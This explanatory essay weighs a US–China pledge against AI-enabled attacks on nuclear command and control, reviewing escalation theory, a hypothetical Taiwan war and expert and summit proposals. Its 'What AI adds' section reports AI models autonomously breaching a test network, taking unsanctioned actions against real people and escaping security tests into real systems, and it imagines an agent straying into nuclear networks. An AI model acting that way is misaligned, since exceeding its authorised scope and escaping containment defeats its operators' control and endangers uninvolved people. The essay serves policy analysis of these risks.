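# Should the US and China mutually forgo AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command and control?

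## How could an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command and control lead to nuclear war?

Every nuclear-armed state has a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, made up of the sensors, computers, communication links, procedures and people that warn its leaders of an attack and carry their orders to its nuclear forces. Leaders who lose it may be unable to see an attack coming or to reach the crews who would retaliate. An attack on NC3 can therefore look to the targeted country like the first step in a nuclear war.

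The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and are bringing AI into their armed forces, and they could one day fight over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Some American and Chinese experts propose that the two governments promise each other restraint in using AI to hack or physically strike nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An attack is AI-enabled if AI does a substantial part of the work, such as finding targets or software flaws, even if a human ordered it. An attack is autonomous if an AI system starts it without a human deciding to attack. Much of the danger comes from attacks that commanders would order for conventional military reasons.

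### From warning to launch order

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an essay for the Arms Control Association, the retired Air Force lieutenant general Jack Shanahan (2025) lists the five jobs American doctrine gives nuclear command: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces afterwards. NC3 is the means of doing all this. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many networks not classed as nuclear feed into them or could do so.

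Suppose a missile leaves its silo. A satellite detects the heat of the launch, and some minutes later a ground radar detects the missile itself. Staff at a command centre compare the two reports, judge whether the attack is real and alert the national leadership. The leaders consult advisers and choose among plans that officers prepared in peacetime. Their order goes out by satellite, ground transmitter or aircraft to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who check that it is genuine and carry it out.

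An attacker could break this chain at almost any point, with different results. Destroying the satellite leaves only the radar to detect an attack. Tampering with the data could make the staff see a false attack or miss a real one. If the links around the leader fail, a president may have to decide without advisers, or may not learn in time that a decision is needed. Damaging the transmitters keeps the president's order from being delivered. The chain has also failed without an attacker. In 1983, a malfunction in Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, produced a report of incoming American missiles, which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged to be false.

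How much a broken link matters depends on how long leaders are prepared to wait before responding. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles after several independent sensors have confirmed an attack but before the enemy warheads land. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note American claims that China may be moving towards a similar posture. They also quote a retired colonel of China's missile force who put its reaction time at "within a few minutes". A state can tolerate a blinded satellite for a while if it plans to absorb an attack before replying, but not if it plans to launch before the warheads land.

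### Entanglement

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gives the most developed account of how an attack on these systems could start a nuclear war even if nobody wants one. His *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) starts from the fact that American early-warning satellites and radars both watch for nuclear attack and trigger the defences against conventional ballistic missiles. A Chinese commander who wants conventional missiles to get past those defences therefore has a reason to blind the satellites, but doing so would also deprive the United States of part of its nuclear warning.

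An attacker trying to disrupt an enemy's conventional operations may also damage its nuclear command system. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls this an "incidental attack" and gives four reasons why such attacks are becoming more likely or more harmful. Conventional and cyber weapons have become better able to reach command systems. The American system, and probably the Chinese and Russian ones, increasingly relies on dual-use equipment. Cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with fewer backups. Finally, military planners in all three countries now envisage attacks on command systems as part of conventional war.

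A country will interpret such an attack in light of what it already fears. Chinese strategists have long worried that the US could launch a first strike on their nuclear forces, perhaps using only conventional weapons, and that American missile defences might then stop the few surviving missiles. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several ways in which a conventional war could feed that worry. American forces might hit a radar or communications link that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. They might hunt Chinese attack submarines in a way that looks just like hunting the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Or they might destroy a nuclear missile by mistake, because some Chinese missiles have nuclear and conventional versions that look alike. If Chinese leaders conclude that they are about to lose their second-strike capability,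 the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, they come under pressure to act while they still can, which strategists call crisis instability.

The United States is less likely to fear that China could disarm it, but Acton argues that it has other reasons to escalate. The first, which he calls misinterpreted warning, is that American officials could see their warning satellites stop working and wrongly conclude that nuclear missiles will follow. The second, which he calls the damage-limitation window, arises from American plans to limit the harm from an enemy's nuclear weapons by destroying as many as possible before they are launched. These plans require sophisticated sensors and communications, for instance to find mobile launchers, so an attack on those systems could persuade officials that they must act now or lose the option. Acton later added a preface to clarify that he does not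 believe a damage-limitation operation would work against China or Russia. He worries that leaders in a large war may be reluctant to give up the option anyway, perhaps because nobody has made clear to them how badly it would go.

This argument rests on doctrine and equipment. There is no wartime record of one nuclear power blinding another's warning satellites, so no one knows how likely leaders would be to draw the frightening conclusion. Acton and two colleagues who study the issue from the Chinese side also report that strategists in China and Russia do not generally regard inadvertent escalation, caused by an act that the other side finds more threatening than the actor expected, as a serious risk. The three consider this confidence itself dangerous because leaders who do not expect misunderstandings take fewer precautions in peacetime and are more likely to assume the worst about ambiguous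 events in wartime.

### A hypothetical case: one relay station in a Taiwan war

In a hypothetical war over Taiwan, China and the United States have so far used only conventional weapons. Chinese missiles are hitting American ships and air bases. American commanders find a relay station on the mainland that carries firing orders to conventional missile brigades, and they decide to disable it. The station also carries orders to nuclear brigades nearby. This is plausible because some Chinese missile bases run both kinds of brigade and probably house some of their communications together.

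The Americans know what they want from the strike. They may not know about the nuclear traffic, or they may know and assume that Beijing can reach those brigades in other ways. At this stage they fear losing more ships.

Chinese leaders know that they have lost a link to part of their nuclear force, but not why. American officials can tell them that they were interested only in the conventional missiles, but officials preparing a first strike would say the same thing. The Chinese leaders fear that the next attack will hit launchers that can no longer receive orders. To protect their mobile nuclear missiles, they move them out of their garrisons, which makes them harder to hit.

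American analysts see China moving its nuclear missiles in the middle of a war. A country that fears an attack disperses its missiles, but a country preparing to fire them might do the same. Almost all Chinese analysts trust China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, but foreign officials trust it less. American commanders also start to worry about losing their own satellites and about what they could still do against the launchers without them, and someone argues for striking the launchers that day.

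When these steps happen at human speed, there is time between them. A team of hackers may need weeks to get into a network, and in that time its members learn a lot about what the network carries. Leaders may still misjudge the attack, but they have hours or days to notice that no follow-up attack has come, ask over a hotline what happened, or learn from an officer that the relay station also served conventional brigades.

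### What AI adds

AI bears on this case in four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven. The evidence is strongest that AI helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. These attackers exploited only old weaknesses, but AI let them work faster, on a larger scale and more persistently, at lower cost.

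A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, gives a better idea of what the strongest models can do. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

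The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines were running automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to notice the intruder and respond. A configuration error gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the old equipment that working organisations accumulate.

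None of this shows that an AI system could breach NC3. Zero Energy is one company network, while NC3 combines many systems of different ages and designs with procedures and people who can communicate by telephone. An attacker would have to get in from outside, without the accidental head start, against defenders who expect attacks. No government has published the results of a comparable test on its nuclear systems, and none is likely to. But Acton's argument does not require a breach of the innermost nuclear network. It also applies to a successful attack on a shared communications system, and perhaps to an intrusion that the victim discovers and cannot explain. The AISI result is more relevant to these cases, though still indirect.

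Second, AI could help an attacker find hidden nuclear forces. A country's second-strike capability depends largely on mobile launchers and submarines because an enemy cannot easily locate them. Shanahan considers the wide use of AI to detect and continuously track such forces especially destabilising, as it would give the side being tracked a reason to fire early. Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing who expect that American technology for tracking mobile launchers will, once mature, threaten Chinese and Russian retaliation. They also cite a 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argues for road-mobile missiles because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. The same methods would presumably work on mobile command posts. These are forecasts, and no one has publicly demonstrated reliable tracking, but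 a country that believes its forces can be tracked may still feel pressure to fire early in a crisis.

A third danger is speed. The British defence ministry has warned of "machine-speed escalation", in which automated systems on the two sides react to each other faster than people can follow. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which language models sped up decisions and pushed towards escalation or nuclear use. It is doubtful how far these results apply to real command staffs, since no government has said it would hand such decisions to a language model. Fifteen hours for one intrusion is also too slow to count as machine speed in this sense, but at $168 a run, an attacker could afford to work on hundreds of networks at once.

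Finally, an AI system may do something that nobody ordered. AISI (2026) reported that in July 2026, during its own cyber evaluations, models took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the tests, though these actions caused no real-world harm. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, the same summer, systems built by four big American developers, including OpenAI and Google, got out of security tests and into real computer systems. A military operator would surely set tighter limits than a test laboratory, but the system would have to stay out of the enemy's nuclear networks, and the operator may not know where the conventional networks end and the nuclear ones begin.

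In a version of the Taiwan case with AI on both sides, American operators use AI agents to get into Chinese military networks, and the relay station goes down on the same morning as a dozen others. The operators understand each network less well than a human team that had spent weeks inside it, and could easily have missed the nuclear traffic. Leaders in Beijing could have explained away one lost link, but thirteen are harder to dismiss. They order the mobile missiles out as before, but if they believe that American AI can track launchers on the road, dispersal no longer reassures them. Some of their advisers begin to talk about using the missiles before losing them.

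American leaders see a reaction that seems out of proportion to what they ordered. If an agent strayed from a conventional network into a nuclear one, the president could assure Beijing in good faith that nobody had touched its nuclear command, and be wrong. Chinese defensive software may meanwhile have cut more links to contain the intrusion, making the damage look worse to the people who rely on them. All this could happen before a senior officer receives the first report on the original attack. The people involved have the same motives as in the slower version, but they have less time to find out that they have misread each other and know less about what their own side did.

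### SIPRI's assessment and two recent wars

Su and colleagues published SIPRI's assessment of these risks in October 2025. They reviewed official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing in the nuclear-armed states, and consulted experts and officials. They identified what governments and specialists worry about, but did not measure how likely any of it is.

The SIPRI researchers sort the worries into three groups. First, AI inside NC3 could raise false alarms or miss real attacks, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. Second, AI that seems to threaten a rival's second-strike capability could push that rival to build more weapons or adopt a launch-on-warning posture, which leaves less time to catch an error. Third, AI could make conventional weapons and cyber operations more effective against NC3, which would put such attacks within reach of states without nuclear weapons. This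 last group is closest to the Taiwan case, and the researchers can cite actual events to support it.

In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine sent large numbers of AI-guided drones against Russia, and some damaged early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI-based guidance and target recognition, at Pakistan. One strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

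Neither episode led to nuclear use, so both are evidence against the theory. Russia did not use nuclear weapons even after losing part of its nuclear warning equipment in the middle of a war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had little reason to interpret the drones as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Chinese leaders could interpret American drones that way. The Rawalpindi strike is a closer parallel because both countries have nuclear weapons. It ended well, but someone had to make a decision in under a minute, and one such success is weak evidence about what would happen in a longer war.

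### Could AI make NC3 safer?

AI may also help the defender. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says that AI is "enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever" (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. If the people who maintain NC3 can do the same, attackers will have fewer ways in. Acton acknowledged in 2019 that a shift in the cyber balance towards defence would reduce the danger of incidental attacks. But Horne's colleague Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. That is probably especially true of nuclear systems, where a hasty repair could itself cause a failure.

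AI could also improve warning, because it can sift satellite and radar data much faster than people can, which might give leaders more minutes to think. It might help in the Taiwan case too, where a leader who has just lost a relay station urgently needs to know whether missiles are in the air and would be reassured by a confident "no". But that answer requires working sensors, which are among the dual-use targets an enemy may already have hit. Better data also can't establish why the relay station went down, because sensors can detect what the enemy did but not what it intended, and Acton's mechanisms depend on intent.

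AI systems may also be inaccurate, because there is little real data from which they could learn to recognise a nuclear crisis; the world has had few. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance cited by Su and colleagues, warns that people would doubt the decisions of opaque AI in nuclear control systems during an emergency. Tired officers under pressure could just as easily make the opposite mistake, known as automation bias, and trust the system's output too readily.

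Shanahan accepts that AI could improve stability through better early warning and more reliable tracking, but he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits wherever AI greatly shortens the time for a nuclear decision or reduces the human role in it. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though he thought it was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems. His objection applies much less to AI that looks for flaws in NC3 software in peacetime, because that work neither shortens a president's decision time nor reduces the human role in nuclear decisions.

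## What exactly has been proposed, and what have the two governments agreed?

Experts and officials use similar language for promises that would have very different effects. Four of them matter here, running from narrow to wide:

1. Human launch decisions: a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons.
2. No autonomous attack: neither country lets an AI system start an attack on the other's NC3 by itself.
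3. No AI-enabled attack: neither country uses AI to attack the other's NC3, even when a human gives the order.
4. No attack at all: neither country attacks the other's NC3 by any means.

In the hypothetical Taiwan war, American commanders might tell AI agents to disable the relay station that carries orders to both conventional and nuclear missile brigades. This would be consistent with a promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans, because nobody would have used a nuclear weapon. It would also be consistent with a promise to forgo autonomous attacks, because people would have chosen the target and given the order. A ban on AI-enabled attacks would forbid the operation, provided the two governments count a shared relay station as part of NC3. The commanders could still hit the station with a missile that uses no AI, unless the two countries had banned all attacks on NC3.

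Another difference is that the promise about launch decisions concerns how a country controls its own weapons, while a promise not to attack NC3 concerns what it may do to a rival. A government could keep every nuclear decision in human hands and still try to hack its rival's command system.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Most of the proposals that mention AI come from a single Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between experts and former officials. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, have run it since October 2019. In *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?* (2025), the transcript of a Brookings public event, Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, said that people in both capitals had been talking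 about an AI arms race, trust was low, and the two sides had almost no way to discuss the subject. He said the founders started with just the US and China because they thought norms against nuclear proliferation had begun between the superpowers and spread from there.

The teams meet in third countries, and met online during the pandemic. Two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the talks. The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a CISS essay collection.

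Participants cannot commit their governments to anything, and they see this as an advantage. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the American participant David Edelman explained that experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials can then take up an idea or ignore it.

The dialogue's main joint product is a glossary. Early on, the participants found that they did not know exactly what the other side meant by basic terms. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written in spring 2024, lists the first six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". The teams set the two governments' published definitions side by side rather than writing common ones. This helps readers see where the militaries differ, but negotiators of any pledge would still have to agree on what its words mean.

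By then the teams had also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. These principles did not include restraint in attacking NC3. Individual members later proposed such restraint, but the dialogue as a whole did not.

### Who proposes a ban on AI-enabled attacks?

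Colin Kahl explicitly proposes adding to the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi a pledge by the United States and China "not to use AI to interfere with" each other's nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration and later led the American delegation to the dialogue. His proposal is the last of eight suggestions in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange among members of both delegations.

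He makes no exception for attacks that a human orders, and he does not limit the pledge to peacetime. Another suggestion on the same list, that a human should authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet, covers only routine peacetime encounters. So the NC3 pledge would presumably hold in a war over Taiwan, when commanders would be most tempted to break it.

The proposed pledge is only one sentence long, however, and Kahl doesn't define "interfere". The word plainly covers disabling a transmitter or feeding false data to a warning system. It might also cover AI-assisted spying inside a nuclear network, which does no damage but could frighten the country that discovers it. Kahl separately suggests that the two countries agree on what they mean by dangerous actions such as "intentional disruption of function", and the pledge would need a similar agreement on "interfere".

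The Chinese contributors to the exchange support limits but do not propose this one. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants "red lines", meaning military uses of AI that the major powers would treat as strictly off limits, and he leaves the list open. His colleague Xiao Qian also asks for red lines, but she means sensitive subjects on which the two countries will not cooperate.

### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

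Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, returned to the subject in September 2026, two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Washington. They set out an American and a Chinese perspective in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. A Reuters story, which AsiaOne ran as *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), brought the proposals to a wider audience.

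Reuters reports that Sisson would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the same term to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

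Neither position, as reported, rules out attacks that humans order. Sisson's rule would require a human to decide whether to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on NC3, which presupposes that a person might launch one. Both proposals are versions of the promise not to attack autonomously, though Sisson's covers only cyberattacks.

Such a rule would still address one part of the danger. If an American AI agent strayed into a nuclear network, the United States would have broken the rule, because no human had decided to attack NC3. To comply, Washington would have to build and test its agents so that they stay within their orders. But the rule would not protect Chinese leaders from losing the relay station because an American general decided to attack it, and that was the more likely route to war in the Taiwan case.

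### Older proposals that do not depend on AI

Five years earlier, a separate group of American and Chinese authors considered broader restraint in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021). The paper reported on several years of talks between the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The group consulted experts who included retired American generals and professors at the Chinese military's National Defense University.

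Their boldest idea is a formal commitment not to make any cyber intrusion into the core of the other side's NC3. They sketch three ways to define that core. The governments could agree on a general description of it, or each could give the other a list of the parts it considers core. Under the third option, neither would reveal anything in advance. A country that detected an intruder in a core system would tell the other, which would then be expected to withdraw at once. A list would leave less room for dispute about what is covered than a general description, but it would also reveal more to a rival about where to attack.

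This commitment would be wider than Kahl's pledge because it would apply whether or not the intruder used AI and would expressly include spying. The paper gives a good reason for including spying: a country that finds an intruder in its nuclear network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to watch or to prepare an attack. The paper also explains that a state would be giving up inside access to a rival's NC3, which might reveal that the rival is getting ready to fire.

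The commitment would also cover only cyber operations, so a missile strike on the same system would not violate it. And it would protect only core NC3 systems, not the dual-use systems that support them. Attacks on those dual-use systems are among the paper's four most worrying kinds of incident, and the shared relay station in the Taiwan case could well be excluded.

Chinese participants generally welcomed such restraint, while the American experts largely found it "inadvisable or impractical". Kahl, a former American official, later proposed the pledge about AI, but the recorded Chinese support is for a commitment that would cover every cyber intrusion. Neither amounts to acceptance of the other, and none of these people spoke for a government.

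Perkovich and colleagues also considered three smaller commitments. Each government could require its senior leaders to approve any cyber operation against NC3. Sisson's later rule is similar but would let a human at any level of the chain make the decision. The two governments could also ban all attacks on a short list of satellites that are especially important for NC3. Finally, each could take responsibility for hackers who act under its direction or from its territory. Reactions to this last proposal were reversed, with American experts stressing the shared interest and Chinese experts doubting that it was feasible in the political climate of the time.

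Acton has proposed similar restraint. In a 2020 essay on cyber warfare, he considered it potentially workable for each state to refrain from its own most escalatory cyber operations, and for states to agree on norms of behaviour. In 2021, he and two Carnegie colleagues proposed that the United States, Russia and China keep their spacecraft a minimum distance from one another's high-altitude satellites, some of which are important for early warning. That would make a surprise attack from nearby harder but would not stop someone from hacking a satellite or its ground station.

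### Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024

The two governments first reached an agreement when Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024. The White House said they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Shanahan calls this a "nonbinding consensus", and Chinese experts also treat it as agreed.

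People have since interpreted the wording too broadly. In the CISS collection, Sun describes a consensus that nuclear weapons are always under human control, which seems to cover targeting, maintenance and much else. The presidents spoke only of the decision to use the weapons. They did not mention AI in early warning or in choosing targets, and they did not promise to refrain from interfering with each other's NC3.

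The Track II talks may have prepared this statement, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the principle by spring 2024. At the Brookings event two months after Lima, Kahl said the participants were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the talks, went further and traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University also credits Track II talks in general with "tangible policy impact".

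Forrest's version is hard to accept because the teams published the glossary in August 2024, months after they had agreed on the principle without it. Kahl's more modest version is plausible, but he led one of the delegations, and neither he nor Forrest offered any record of the idea passing from the talks to the officials who negotiated the statement. The Biden administration had already committed the United States to human control of nuclear launch in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the idea was not new to Washington. The talks may have shown American officials that well-connected Chinese experts would accept the same principle. The governments' own AI dialogue seems a less likely source because it met only once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, calls that meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' podcast. Still, presidents' aides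 have other channels, and the influence of Track II talks is hard to trace because the talks are deniable.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, as Xiao and colleagues report. The agreement revived the official talks that had lapsed after Geneva, but it included no commitments on NC3.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments published accounts that only partly overlap, both quoted by Lonergan. According to the Chinese readout, the countries can continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The readout also states that "AI must be kept under human control". The American fact sheet lists more specific arrangements: a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November 2026, and "a bilateral communication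 channel for SI incidents".

The White House said the leaders had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese readout still refers to AI. Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, and notes that they have no means of enforcement or verification. They might help a government explain an attack on NC3 after it happened, but they do not forbid one.

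The broadest American claim so far followed the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Reuters' account, carried as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gives two further versions from the same interview: that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

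The first version covers every military decision, while the others cover only major ones, a term Bessent did not define. Commanders might not consider a silent intrusion into one relay station a major operation, although Chinese leaders might consider it the most important event of the day. "Involved" is also a weak requirement. Sun has warned that in many systems supposedly under human control, the person's role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight", and an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is involved in all of them. Even on a generous reading, Bessent described only a promise not to carry out autonomous attacks on any target, including NC3, which would still allow attacks that humans order.

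Beijing's account of the meeting reports no agreement on military decisions. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua and published on the Chinese government's website, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view of what should happen. His remark is compatible with Bessent's version, but it is also close to what China had already said in September. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

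The table sets the agreements and the main proposals against the four promises.

| Agreement or proposal | Closest promise | Attacks on NC3 it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, 2024 | Human launch decisions | All |
| Trump and Xi, Beijing and Washington, 2026 | None: a dialogue and an incident channel | All |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 2026, in Bessent's account | No autonomous attack, perhaps only for "major" actions | Any that involves a human |
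| Jiang, as Reuters reports | Human launch decisions and no autonomous attack | Any that a human orders |
| Sisson, as Reuters reports | No autonomous attack, by cyber means | Any that a human starts |
| Kahl | No AI-enabled attack | Any that does not use AI |
| Perkovich and colleagues, senior approval | No autonomous attack, by cyber means | Any that senior leaders approve |
| Perkovich and colleagues, no intrusion | No attack at all, but only by cyber means and on the core | Physical attacks, and cyberattacks outside the core |
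| Perkovich and colleagues, satellites | No attack at all, for certain satellites | Attacks on everything else |

Neither government had publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals when Reuters reported on them in September. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have a tariff truce to settle.

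## Would the two governments and their militaries accept such a pledge?

Neither military has taken a public position on banning AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command and control, so the best guide to whether they would accept a ban is what each would lose by it. Biden and Xi gave up little in 2024 when they agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch, since neither military was asking to let a machine make that decision. But a pledge not to attack the other side's command system with AI would remove an option that war planners may want.

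### What American planners would give up

American planners could have two reasons to attack China's NC3. One is damage limitation. If a president believed that China was about to launch its missiles, cutting the links between Beijing and the missile crews might stop some of the launches without having to find and destroy each launcher. The other is to disrupt China's conventional operations, as in the Taiwan case.

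*Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Jones, 2019) examines the first reason. Jones worked on NC3 policy for the Pentagon but was writing in a personal capacity. She wrote that disrupting an enemy's command system could be "the key to avoiding or limiting damage from a pending strike". The attacker might jam signals, destroy satellites, cut undersea cables or hack computers. She would first target the part of the system that controls the fitting of warheads to missiles. If the warheads were already fitted, or the weapons were at sea, the attacker would have to target the leaders' conference links or the channels that carry launch orders. But she warned that the victim might respond with nuclear weapons, and that leaders under such stress may not follow their own stated policy.

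Many American specialists would be reluctant to give up damage limitation. *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop that Lawrence Livermore held in December 2025, reports that the United States keeps forces for striking an enemy's nuclear weapons to limit damage, while Russia and China do not. The participants thought this helped to protect allies and to discourage escalation once a war had begun. Japan, for example, may be more likely to believe that the United States would risk nuclear war on its behalf if the United States could reduce the damage to its own cities. Many participants would not trade these benefits for promised changes to Russian and Chinese weapons programmes. They were not discussing a pledge on NC3, and they did not speak for the government. Still, people who would refuse that trade are unlikely to give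 up attacks on command systems in return for a promise that may be harder to check.

How much the pledge limited American commanders in a conventional war would depend on which networks it covered. If it covered only the innermost nuclear links, they would have to give up few targets. If it also covered relay stations shared by nuclear and conventional forces, they would have to leave some of China's conventional missile force in contact with its headquarters. According to Arroyo and colleagues, American strategy relies on winning quickly, before an aggressor can achieve a fait accompli. A commander with days to stop an invasion of Taiwan would find it hard not to attack such a station.

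A ban limited to AI-enabled attacks seems easier to accept than a ban on all attacks on nuclear command and control, because commanders could still use other means. But if analysts use AI to find a relay station in satellite images, a strike on it with an ordinary missile could count as AI-enabled. As AI spreads through intelligence and planning, a pledge that seemed modest when the governments signed it could come close to prohibiting all attacks on these systems.

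### What American officials have said

American officials have spoken fairly often about AI in their own nuclear command. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, repeated the commitment to the Senate in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term. According to Saalman (2026), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for SIPRI, Cotton also wanted AI to speed up human decisions and saw opportunities to use it in the nuclear systems themselves.

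The Trump administration did not publish a posture review in 2025. Saalman found that it had not explicitly overturned the 2022 commitment, and Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 suggests the same. But Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, could not tell how far the review from Trump's first term still applied, and found that the administration's AI Action Plan did not mention AI in nuclear command. The rules below the level of the president's decision are also limited. In February 2025, participants at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) knew of no agreed American guidance for judging where AI belongs in NC3.

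American officials have said almost nothing publicly about attacking an adversary's NC3. Cotton spoke of protecting American systems from attack, and the 2022 commitment covers only American nuclear decisions. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The remark does not make clear whether those options include attacks on Chinese command posts. Officials have reason to be vague, since promising to spare the command posts would reassure Beijing in a war, while threatening them could push it towards faster launch procedures.

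Washington has been much clearer about attacks on its own system. In 2018 the first Trump administration reserved the right to consider using nuclear weapons in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". According to the policy as quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), these include attacks on the command and control of American or allied nuclear forces and on their warning systems. The Obama administration had not tried to define the extreme circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons, and a critic writing for NTI worried about what officials would later add to the new category. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) also warned that a breakthrough leaving American nuclear command highly vulnerable would "dramatically affect" the forces and policy the country needs.

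Supporters of a pledge can point out that American officials who think a non-nuclear attack on NC3 could warrant a nuclear response should expect Chinese leaders to think so too. A sceptic could answer that the United States already deters such attacks with the threat of nuclear retaliation, and need not restrict itself in exchange for a Chinese promise as well. That threat is probably more convincing against a missile strike on a warning radar than against a covert cyber intrusion whose source is uncertain, and AI makes such intrusions easier.

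Current American rules on autonomous weapons would not fill the gap. Saalman explains that officials speak of "human control" over nuclear decisions but only of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over conventional force. A drone sent to destroy a Chinese command post would be a conventional weapon, so the looser standard would apply. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts cyber capabilities, so it does not cover the kind of attack for which Sisson most wants to require human authorisation.

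### What Congress has done

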